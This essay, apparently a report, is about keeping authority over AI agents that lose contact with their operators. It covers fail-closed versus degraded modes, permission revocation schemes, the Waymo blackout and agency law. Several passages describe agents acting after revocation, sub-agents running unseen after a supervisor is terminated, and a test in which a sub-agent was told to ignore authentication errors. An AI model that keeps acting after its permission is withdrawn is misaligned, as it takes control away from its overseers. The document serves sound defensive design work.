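The depot's software failed open. If it had failed closed at 09:00, it would have blocked every order, including the two that head office would have allowed. In a degraded mode, the agent might have bought only filters and brake pads. The choice looks simple at the depot because not placing an order changes nothing, at least for a while, but many other agents control things that are already moving.

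### When stopping is an action

A drone that loses contact in flight cannot stop by cutting its motors, because it would fall on whatever is below. It has to hover, land on the spot or fly home, without anyone confirming the manoeuvre. Hovering drains the battery, landing may put the drone on a motorway, and the route home may cross airspace that has closed since the link failed.

A car that loses contact halfway across a junction has a similar problem. It can brake and block traffic from four directions, or keep driving without supervision, though perhaps only for the few seconds it needs to reach the kerb.

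Neither stopping nor continuing is the right default for every infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. A pump that loses its connection to the hospital's records can't tell whether a doctor has changed the prescription. Stopping a drug that holds up the patient's blood pressure could kill them within minutes. But if the drug is an opioid and the doctor has just cut the dose, continuing at the old rate could stop the patient's breathing.

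Refusing to act is safe only when doing nothing leaves the world in an acceptable state. Declining a card payment is safe because the customer keeps the money and the shop keeps the goods. A machine in motion has to take further actions to reach a safe state, so designers have to choose that state and give the machine standing permission to reach it. For example, a robot arm that is barred from starting new work still needs permission to put down the engine it is holding.

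### The case for refusal

Those who favour refusal start from the difference between reasoning and acting. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that people can ignore or revise the information a model's reasoning produces, but may be unable to undo its actions. Agents also propose actions faster than people can review them. Fatmi says existing agent software tends to respond to a failure with retries, fallbacks or silent execution when it should refuse.

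Faramesh puts a gate between the agent's reasoning and its tools. It works as follows:

1. The gate converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same action look identical.
2. It compares that form with the policy and the current state of the system. It then permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person.
3. It records the decision, along with the version of the policy it applied.
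4. If it permits the action, it issues a signed permit for that action alone. The tool refuses to run without one.

An action goes ahead only if the gate explicitly permits it. If the policy is missing, the context is unavailable or the gate fails, the action is refused or deferred, even when the cause is a lost connection.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single computer. The gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials of a timeout or an emergency stop. It also blocked all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version. This result is less useful for a disconnected agent because the gate always had the current version for comparison, as in Shajari's tests.

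Another figure is hard to reconcile with Fatmi's claim that nothing can bypass the gate. Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defining coverage as the share of attempts that did not end in an action running without a valid permit. About seven attempts in 10,000 therefore ended in an action running without one. Fatmi attributes these failures to faults injected by the test software and to deliberately malformed requests, but real systems also have faults and malformed requests.

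Deferral needs extra care in an outage because there may be nobody to answer. If deferred requests stay valid for too long, a person could come back to hundreds of them at once and approve orders that no longer make sense.

#### Rebuilding authority for every action

A stricter version appeared in May. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, argues that permission should never carry over from one moment to the next. Before every action, the system has to establish its authority again from current facts. It can do so only if three conditions hold:

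- It can observe every fact that the permission depends on, with little enough uncertainty.
- None of those facts depends on another that the system has yet to resolve.
- The facts don't violate any rule that must always hold.

Fernandez gives the example of a payment that depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator. The system tolerates an uncertainty of up to 0.2 in each.

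| What the system finds | Result |
|---|---|
| All three facts are acceptable, and the uncertainty about the risk is 0.1 | Execute |
| All three facts are known, but the payment exceeds the limit | Deny |
| The uncertainty about the risk is 0.35 | Halt |

"Deny" means the system has determined that it lacks authority, and "halt" means it can't determine whether it has authority. After a halt, the system looks for the missing information and tries again. The distinction would help staff at the depot decide whether to drop an order or wait. An order for 350 euros breaks the rules whether or not the link works, so they should drop it. An order for 150 euros might only need to wait for head office.

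Fernandez guarantees that no action runs without established authority and that a halted system resumes once it can observe the missing facts. For the depot, the second guarantee could mean waiting until 15:00.

A proof also shows that if conditions keep changing, any system that doesn't recompute its authority when it acts will eventually act on invalid authority. The proof assumes that the facts behind an approval stop being valid before the action takes place, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. It explains how the failure arises but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

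The outcome depends on which facts the system has to check. If the depot's list includes "head office confirms that the permission still stands", the agent halts at 09:00, and the elaborate method gives the same result as failing closed. If the list covers only the price, the supplier and the stock level, the agent can observe all three and places all 72 orders. The method can't detect that a permission has been withdrawn unless somebody has listed the permission as a fact to check.

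In Fernandez, one of the system's decision codes covers cases where the system can establish only part of its authority. The system then narrows the range of actions and evaluates them again. This is close to a degraded mode, but one the system works out during operation.

### The case for continuing

By contrast, Meyer and Larmanjat (March 2026), writing for Google Cloud's security office in *Disconnected but resilient*, warn that vehicles and industrial infrastructure could fail if their agents lose the internet. Most systems would stop when the connection is cut, they write, but agents in these settings have to keep working.

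Their main proposal is to change the model when the link fails. While connected, the agent sends difficult problems to a large model in the cloud, such as Gemini. When disconnected, it uses a smaller model on the device, such as Gemma, and keeps the context of what it was doing, which is stored in databases on the device. Sensors that run on coin-cell batteries get far smaller models that can do only simple tasks, such as spotting anomalies.

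Switching to a smaller model keeps the agent able to act, but doesn't settle whether it still has permission. The smaller model is also likely to have worse judgement in unfamiliar situations, and the switch happens just as human supervision stops. If an operator would hesitate to let the large model work alone, the smaller one should probably have fewer permissions during an outage.

Meyer and Larmanjat would still limit agents with fixed safety interlocks between the model and its tools, which work without a network. If a command would move a robot arm outside its safe range, for example, the interlock puts the arm into a safe state. An agent should also detect when a sensor has stopped sending data instead of making up the missing readings.

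Such interlocks protect against actions that are dangerous under any policy. They would not have helped at the depot, where a 200-euro order for brake pads was harmless until 09:10 and looked the same afterwards. Meyer and Larmanjat also call for the ability to patch or halt rogue agents in disconnected environments, which is the hard part, but give no method for it. Google sells both the cloud service and the software for devices, so it has a commercial interest in agents that keep working offline. Still, the point about vehicles and industrial plant is sound, because a machine that can only stop may be dangerous.

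### Degraded modes

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents AAM/5C, a model that offers useful vocabulary for degraded modes. Goujon, an architect at IBM France, divides authorization among separate parts of a system. One part proposes an act, a second decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorization, and an enforcement point verifies the authorization before the act is carried out. Every allowed act must carry either an "act token" or a "capability envelope".

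If the agent needs a fresh token for each act, it has to stop as soon as it loses contact with the service that issues them. An envelope that authorizes a bounded set of acts in advance can remain usable offline. Head office could give the depot an envelope for filters and brake pads, and require a separate token for anything else.

According to Goujon, the architecture guarantees that every admitted act carries a verified authorization if three assumptions hold: a correct enforcement point covers every route to an action, the keys are intact, and the act carried out is the one verified. But the issuer may have withdrawn an envelope that still passes verification. The model is also purely conceptual. Goujon labels its performance figures as design targets and reports no measurements.

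#### Choosing what may continue

A simple calculation can help an operator sort actions. Let *q* be the chance that the operator has withdrawn permission, *H* the harm from acting without permission, and *B* the harm from holding back an action that the operator still wants. Acting does less harm on average when

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose returning an unwanted box of filters costs the depot 45 euros, and going without a needed box costs it 5 euros in delays. The agent should order the filters if the chance of a withdrawal is below 10%. For a 200-euro part that can't be returned, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

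The same operator can fail closed for some actions and continue with others. A pump delivering the drug that holds up a patient's blood pressure should keep running even if the prescription has quite likely changed, because *B* is so large. An agent controlling a valve that could flood a street should refuse to act on the slightest doubt, because *H* is so large.

The weak point is *q*, which is usually a guess. *q* tends to rise as an outage goes on, so a degraded mode could allow fewer actions at each stage, within whatever staleness limit applies.

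#### Offline settings in practice

agentkernel, a program that runs AI coding agents inside isolated virtual machines, has four settings for when its policy server is unreachable.

| Setting | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fail closed | Refuse all operations |
| Cached with expiry | Use the saved rules until they reach an age set by the operator |
| Cached indefinitely | Use the saved rules without a time limit |
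| Default policy | Fall back on a built-in set of rules |

A code comment calls the third setting the "least secure". The fourth could serve as a degraded mode if the built-in rules are narrower than the usual ones.

In the code of version 0.18.1, the program uses "cached with expiry" if it doesn't recognise the setting. An operator who types "fail-closed" with a hyphen instead of the expected underscore therefore gets saved rules rather than refusal, and this step produces no error message. That fallback is a reasonable compromise for an operator who never chose a setting, but a bad result for one who chose the strictest.

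The function that loads saved rules also returns them when the fail-closed setting is typed correctly. According to a comment in the code, the calling code has to handle the refusal by trying the server first. Under the default-policy setting, the function likewise returns any saved rules. As a precaution, the "cached with expiry" setting treats saved rules as expired if a wrong clock makes them appear to come from the future. An operator can't learn all this from the setting names, and would do better to disconnect the server in a test and watch what happens.

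### San Francisco, December 2025

The best-documented example of the problems that stopping can cause comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives this account of the day:

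| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some signals went dark, and the cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rose far above the usual volume, and answers slowed down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended the service and sped up the recall |

Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of one that "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

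Waymo notes that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, including heavy traffic and erratic human drivers. The total also doesn't give a failure rate for junctions. For context, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts more weight on the harm. It reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyer told the regulator in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Both descriptions can be true, which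 is a good reason to ask what happened in each instance as well as how many there were.

SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a misreading of the 1,593 stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's figures, as 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

#### A slow answer instead of a broken link

The power cut also took out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that robotaxis could lose contact with their remote staff. But in its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't list lost coverage as a cause. By that account, the cars could reach the remote staff but the staff couldn't keep up, which would leave a car waiting at a junction much as lost contact would.

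The incident is therefore only indirect evidence about disconnection, but it is good evidence about what happens when many agents stop and ask for help at once. One car waiting three minutes for an answer is a nuisance, but when a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing answers, the queue grows and the waits get longer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order.

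Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right, because the cars followed a rule that Waymo had adopted as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller, and that had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo's figures show the disruption that waiting caused, but nobody can count the collisions it prevented. Some of the requests may also have been justified because the situation was uncertain. The figures therefore don't establish that the cars should have driven on.

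Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, it now makes one decision for the whole area instead of hundreds at separate junctions. However, a car that lost contact before the region was marked would presumably not receive the update. A rule stored in the car beforehand, such as "clear the junction, then pull over", would work without a connection.

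#### Wuhan, March 2026

A stoppage in China may have been closer to a true loss of contact. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

Police blamed a "system failure". Customer service staff linked the stoppage to network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed a cause at the time. The case shows that a whole fleet can stop at once in places where stopping is dangerous, though lost contact may not have been the trigger.

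### An aircraft that did not turn back

Unmanned aircraft have long had a form of degraded mode. Their operators store a lost-link procedure on board, which typically sends the aircraft to a chosen point to regain contact or land. The procedure defines what "stop" means for an aircraft in flight, but it can also fail.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have followed its stored procedure and returned to base, but it flew on for about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

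Software that runs only during outages gets less use than the rest of the system, so its faults can stay hidden until somebody needs it. The operator of an AI agent should therefore test it by cutting the link in the middle of different tasks and checking that the agent reaches the intended state.

### What the law requires

German law explicitly requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a "minimal-risk state" if its radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorized access to it. Under section 1e of the road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), last amended in May 2026, the vehicle must have a sufficiently stable and protected link, in particular to its "technical supervision". This is a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres, but who doesn't have to watch it constantly.

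Section 1d defines that state as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and with proper regard for traffic. A car that loses contact in the middle of a junction may therefore have to drive on to a safer place before stopping. German law requires a stop but allows the actions needed to stop safely, much as a degraded mode would.

Section 1e does not specify how many seconds a link must be silent before it counts as broken. It is also unclear whether the duty would have applied to the cars in San Francisco if their link was working and only the answers were late. When a vehicle enters the minimal-risk state, the supervising person must contact the passengers immediately, which could be hard if the vehicle stopped because it lost the link. The operator would then need a second channel, such as the passengers' own phones.

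The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as those used on farms and building sites. It requires that a remote supervisor be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. If the machine is controlled wirelessly, a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to work out whether stopping would prevent one, which suits a category that ranges from slow carts to heavy diggers.

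US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon doesn't select and engage targets that an authorized operator hasn't already selected. The craft can keep flying, since the rule restricts only the decision with the gravest consequences. But the rule doesn't address orders that have gone stale. A target that the operator selected before the link failed remains selected, even if the operator has since changed their mind.

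#### Guidance for software agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued security guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance does not address lost connectivity. Some of its recommendations are relevant, but they conflict once an agent loses contact.

The agencies recommend that agents stop by default when uncertain and refer the issue to a human reviewer. A disconnected agent can stop but may be unable to reach its reviewer. The agencies also want a central decision point to verify authorization for each request, and they warn that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at startup. Taken literally, verifying every request centrally would make a disconnected agent fail closed. But the agencies also recommend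 "graceful degradation", so that agents keep some of their functions when others fail.

An operator can reconcile these recommendations by deciding in advance which functions keep running during an outage. The agencies also give advice that helps with this decision, which is to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

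## Revocation: withdrawing permission from an agent that cannot be reached

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. An operator chooses stopping rules and degraded modes before an outage, but may have to revoke a permission during one. Head office tried to revoke its agent's permission at 09:10, ten minutes after the link had failed, and the agent placed another 70 orders.

Expiry, deletion and undoing are easy to confuse with revocation, but each depends on something different.

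| Measure | Example at the depot | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The permission ends at 11:00, a time head office fixed when it granted the permission | A correct clock at the depot |
| Revocation | Head office withdraws the permission at 09:10 | A message reaching whatever checks the orders |
| Deletion | Head office removes the agent's account and everything attached to it | A message reaching every system with a copy |
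| Undoing | Head office cancels an order for brake pads | The supplier's agreement |

Sources differ on how much to delete after revoking an agent's permission. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after revocation and so remain a dormant threat, and recommends removing its identity from every connected system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) to keep revocation distinct from deletion and preserve the audit records. An operator can do both by deleting the agent's entitlements and keeping the record of its actions. If head office erased everything at 09:10, it would struggle to account for the 72 orders at 15:00.

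### Why an offline check misses a withdrawal

A withdrawal can't affect a wholly offline check until it arrives, which is why the depot's software kept approving orders after 09:10. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) treats this as a hard limit, because no protocol can deliver new information to a gateway it can't reach.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, met the same difficulty when they designed signed tokens for agents that book travel. If a service can check every part of a token offline, they write, revoking it is "extremely hard or even impossible". They suggest three ways around this:

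- The issuer makes tokens that last about five minutes, and declines to renew a revoked one.
- The service follows each token back through the tokens it derives from and confirms that all of them are still valid.
- The issuer publishes an accumulator, a short cryptographic summary of the valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the summary, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the token.

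Only the five-minute token helps during an outage. A service can't confirm the status of earlier tokens without a connection, and a service with an old copy of the summary would still accept a token that the issuer had since removed. Subramanian and Sengupta consider an online check acceptable in most cases because networks are nearly everywhere. That is reasonable for booking a hotel in Paris, but an online check doesn't help the depot during an outage.

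*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) has the same limit. A verifier can reject a credential withdrawn before it expires only if it has received and stored separate evidence of the withdrawal. The design leaves immediate revocation to future work.

Notice of a withdrawal must reach the machine that checks the permission, which may not be the one that uses it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that copy and rewrite themselves. An offline copy could return with a permission that its ancestor has since lost. In their design, a broker compares the agent's ancestry with the current record of withdrawals before allowing each protected action, so the copy's next attempt fails even though no message reached it. Restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore its old permission, because the restored version counts as a new agent.

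This works when the agent is offline and the broker isn't. It wouldn't work at the depot, because the broken link cuts head office off from the checking software there. Head office can still reach the depot's suppliers, though. If it had contacted them at 09:10 and they had agreed to refuse the depot's orders, the agent could have kept ordering until 15:00 without getting anything.

### Blocked-card lists

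When most shops had no terminal that could contact a bank, card networks sent them printed bulletins of lost and stolen cards, and cashiers looked up the numbers. Later terminals could store such a list. The EMV standard for chip cards calls it an exception file, and the terminal sets a flag if the card's number appears on it.

A stored list works without a link, but only for cards that were on it when the link failed. The terminal accepts a card stolen after the last update, because it treats any number missing from the list as unblocked. If the list never arrived, the terminal accepts every blocked card.

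A revocation list therefore needs a date. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, has a similar weakness because news of a withdrawal may pass through several caches before reaching the service that needs it. The proposal recommends that the result of each check include the source of the status, when it was observed and how fresh it is. With that information, a service can at least decline to rely on an outdated list.

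Expiry also keeps the list manageable. Once a card has expired, the terminal has another reason to refuse it, so the network can drop it from the list. If issuers block *r* cards a day and a blocked card has on average *d* days left before it expires, the list settles at about

*r* × *d*

entries. With 1,000 cards a day and 500 days left, that is 500,000 entries. If cards had only 50 days left, it would be 50,000. Shorter permissions reduce both the damage from a missed withdrawal and the amount of revocation data that each site has to store.

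### Web certificates

The issuer of a website's certificate may need to revoke it before it expires, for instance because somebody has stolen the site's key. Browsers could download the issuer's list of revoked certificates or ask the issuer about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

If the issuer's server didn't answer the online check, browsers usually loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would have made thousands of working websites unreachable. But someone who had stolen a site's key and could intercept its traffic could often block the check too, so it often failed against the attacks it was meant to catch. Chrome dropped routine online checks in 2012 and relied instead on a selective list of revoked certificates that Google sends to the browser.

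Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates on a very large scale, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. Its main reason was privacy, since each OCSP query could show the issuer which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. An agent that asks permission before every action gives its overseer a similarly detailed record of its activity. A company may welcome that record if it runs the permission service itself, but less so if an outside firm does.

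The industry has meanwhile turned to expiry. Richard Hicks' *47 day certificates* reports that the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of public web certificates in stages.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
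| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

DigiCert keeps certificate validity one day below each new maximum, probably as a safety margin (*tls ssl certificate validity*). UW–Madison tells its staff to expect a stricter limit of 90 days, starting at the end of 2026, because of how its supplier is implementing Google Chrome's policies (*SSL/TLS Certificate*, 2025). This fits Rivest's view that whoever relies on a proof should decide how recent it has to be.

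The cuts apply only to new certificates. Existing ones keep their original lifetime, according to DNSimple's *SSL Certificate Validity Changes*. A 200-day certificate issued on 14 March 2027 will therefore last until the end of September, long after the maximum has fallen to 100 days. An operator that shortens how long its agents' permissions last will face the same delay, so it should make the change well before it expects to need it.

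A browser with no link can still apply the expiry date if its clock is right. But 47 days suits websites much better than agents. If the depot's agent worked around the clock, it could place 13,536 orders in that time, worth up to 2.7 million euros.

### Permissions that agents pass on

Agents make revocation harder by sharing their permissions. An agent may split a job among several sub-agents and give each a narrower version of its own permissions. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder create these narrower versions without contacting the issuer. This is convenient offline, but the issuer may not know how many versions exist or who has them.

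South calls revocation in these arrangements "largely unsolved". If a user withdraws the main agent's access, there is no clear way to pass the withdrawal down a chain of offline tokens at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one possible result, in which an operator terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen.

South points to standards for sending news of a revocation quickly, including the Shared Signals Framework, which organizations use to tell one another about security events. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) builds on that framework. When the organization's login service revokes an agent's access, a signal causes the agent's authenticator to destroy the corresponding keys. The destruction is permanent, so a later outage does not undo the revocation, but an outage that begins before the signal arrives can block it.

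South therefore recommends capping the number of times an agent can use a credential, which limits the damage the agent can do if revocation comes late. A site can enforce that cap while disconnected, subject to the constraints already described for action limits.

#### When the message arrives but the agent carries on

A revocation message can reach the right organization without stopping the agent. Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, queues it, and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores it; every gateway enforces it; and no further forbidden effects occur.

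They then broke the link between one receiver and its gateways. Eight gateways guarded files and a database, and two receivers each passed revocations to four of them. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a network rule stopped the second from forwarding it. Of 225 calls made afterwards, 112 went through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on separately built equipment.

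The figure of 112 is the number of calls assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement and a stored message are poor evidence that anything has stopped. In another test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. The gateways denied all 31 later calls when delivery was normal, but when the forwarding path was cut, 344 calls went through and produced 145 changes to files or databases.

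When the depot's link returns at 15:00, head office should therefore wait for proof that the checking software is refusing orders, not just a receipt from the depot's mail server.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Instead of trying to deliver a withdrawal, an operator can make permission depend on a regular signal and stop sending it. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies this to agents that create sub-agents. The recommended settings work as follows:

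1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of the current ten-second period.
2. Each sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to its requests and signs the result with its own key.
3. The service that receives a request checks both signatures. It also confirms that the heartbeat came from the right parent and is no more than three periods old.
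4. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and every sub-agent's requests soon fail.

A sub-agent can continue for at most the permitted age of 30 seconds, plus the ten-second interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds against a predicted limit of 40. In a test with 49 agents in four layers and shorter settings, stopping the top agent shut out the other 48 within 16 seconds.

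The check is outside the agent, so nothing the agent says can override it. Deochake told one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. It kept trying, but all ten of its attempts failed. When the only safeguards were safety instructions and filters, the same trick led to 20 successful calls after the revocation.

Only the check works without a link, because it uses a stored public key and a clock. Whether it leads to the right result depends on where the link breaks.

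| Where the link breaks | What happens to the sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Between the services and a central authority | They work while the parent runs and stop within about 40 seconds of its shutdown |
| Between the parent and its sub-agents | They stop within about 40 seconds, even if nobody has revoked anything |
| Between the operator and the parent | They keep working, because the operator can't shut down the parent |

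If head office sent the heartbeats for the depot's agent, they would stop arriving at 09:00 and the agent would be idle until 15:00, as it would be with a ten-second lease. If a parent agent at the depot sent them, they would keep arriving and all 70 unauthorized orders would go through.

A heartbeat is therefore a very short lease that the sub-agent holds and its parent renews. Deochake acknowledges that the method draws on leases but presents it as the only one compared that offers offline revocation. A short-lived certificate also expires without a network, so the difference between the two is smaller than this suggests. The 90-fold improvement comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token, and it falls to 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate, which Deochake also considers.

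An operator can prepare for a planned outage by having the parent sign heartbeats in advance. Six hours' worth would have kept the depot's agent working until 15:00, but revocation could then have taken six hours too. Theft of the parent's signing key is a worse problem, because the thief can produce new heartbeats indefinitely and the operator can stop this only by telling every service to reject the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware, and accepts that no credential system can revoke a stolen key without a channel to whoever checks it.

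Heartbeats can also go from the agent to a server. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), the server marks the agent "unreachable" after two and a half missed intervals. Head office would then know within minutes, or seconds if the interval were short, that it had lost contact with the depot. This wouldn't stop any orders, but staff would know to start phoning suppliers.

### Withdrawing one delegation

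Sometimes an operator wants to withdraw one grant of authority without disabling every agent below it. Suppose the depot has a price-lookup agent that works for both the buying agent and the repair scheduler. If head office withdraws only the buying agent's right to use it, the scheduler should still be able to look up prices.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents with such a path in network *G*. If the operator withdraws arrow *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

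reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

that is, those whose every path ran through *e*. The lookup agent keeps its authority because a path through the scheduler remains.

Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn arrow would disable the lookup agent. Revoking only within one organization would miss a sub-agent that another company runs, even if its authority depended entirely on the withdrawn arrow.

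Withdrawals made together also need to be assessed together. If head office withdraws both the buying agent's and the scheduler's rights, the lookup agent should stop. But a system that assesses each withdrawal separately finds a remaining path of permission through the other agent each time, so it leaves the lookup agent running. In about 21% of combined withdrawals in randomly generated networks, separate assessment missed at least one agent that should have stopped.

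Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of agent workflows. The verifier accepted all 500 proofs of which agents should lose authority. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority from another source. VERA kept that agent working in all 320 cases, whereas revoking everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation always disabled it.

Those totals are weaker evidence than they appear because the 500 runs are 20 repetitions each of 25 set-ups. The 320 cases may therefore represent only about 16 different withdrawals. VERA's rule also defines the correct answer, so a perfect score shows only that the software follows the rule. The rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would not suit a company that requires two managers to approve a purchase.

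A service that has lost its connection can still check a proof against signed records it already has, without asking a central authority. This check took less than half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. The service can also detect an attempt to replace its record of revocations with an older one. However, it can't act on a revocation it hasn't received, and Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations to another system.

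### Establishing that a permission has no further effects

Even a revocation that reaches every agent may leave work in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that successfully cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the program has exited. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the task, so a worker there can still turn an earlier reservation into a purchase.

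They call the point at which this can no longer happen "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original source of a permission, and quiescence means that nothing can start a new protected action under it. Other work can continue if it has independent permission. The procedure to establish quiescence has four main steps:

1. The operator records that the old permission has ended, which blocks any new delegation under it.
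2. Every service that could carry out an action sets up a "fence", after which it refuses requests that rely on the old permission.
3. The services account for actions they accepted before the fence and for messages still travelling between them.
4. A verifier combines their signed reports and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

The verifier returns "not quiescent" when it finds something still active and "indeterminate" when evidence is missing or contradictory. A lost connection leads to "indeterminate", and no amount of waiting changes the verdict to "quiescent".

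The tests covered 17 scripted cases, and all ended as expected. Without a fence, a scheduled action still went through later, whether the researchers had cancelled the task or ended the permission at its source. When they added fences, the services rejected the late action. These are small demonstrations, and the guarantee covers only services on a complete list drawn up beforehand. It would not cover a forgotten supplier with an open order queue.

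A fence already in place works without a link. Setting one up requires a message, so the depot's own software couldn't have done it at 09:10. From 09:10 to 15:00, head office could still have had an accurate verdict of "indeterminate". This would have been useful because a control panel that showed the permission as "revoked" might have persuaded staff that the buying had stopped.

### Notice in agency law

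Courts dealt with unreachable agents long before computers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarizes the U.S. common-law rules. In it, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal.

Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. An agent has notice of facts it knows or has reason to know, and an effective notification counts as notice even if the agent hasn't read it.

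Section 3.11 protects the people an agent deals with. The end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the agent still has permission.

Suppose the depot were in the United States and had a human buyer. At 09:10 head office emailed the buyer to stop ordering, but the email didn't arrive. The buyer would still have authority, so the company would normally have to pay for all 70 later orders. This seems fair, since neither the buyer nor the suppliers could have known about the instruction, and head office chose to rely on someone it might not be able to reach.

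The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a program isn't an agent in the legal sense and section 3.10 doesn't directly apply. If a court applied the rule by analogy, it would have to decide what counts as notice. Notice could occur, for example, when head office sends the withdrawal, when the depot's computer stores it, when the checking software starts refusing orders, or when a person at the depot finds out.

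Treating a revocation as effective once it is sent is a poor choice, because an operator could then shift its losses to suppliers with a message that nobody could receive. It is more reasonable for the revocation to take effect once it is stored. Liu, Yu and Zhang showed that a stored revocation may never reach the software that enforces it, but the operator chose that software and is better placed than a supplier to fix it. In the depot's outage, the revocation would have been stored at 15:00, after the last order.

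If head office phones the depot manager at 09:10, someone who can switch off the agent has notice of the revocation, even though the agent itself hasn't received it. A court could reasonably expect the company to act on the call. An operator should therefore make sure each site has a person with the authority and the means to stop the agent, and a phone that doesn't rely on the oversight link.

Section 3.11 is easier to apply by analogy because it depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe, regardless of what the software has received. Head office can warn suppliers directly, and a supplier who accepts an order after the warning would find it hard to claim that it believed the agent still had permission. A visible expiry time gives suppliers some of the same warning in advance. If the agent presents a signed mandate that expired at 11:00, a supplier has little excuse for accepting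 it at noon.

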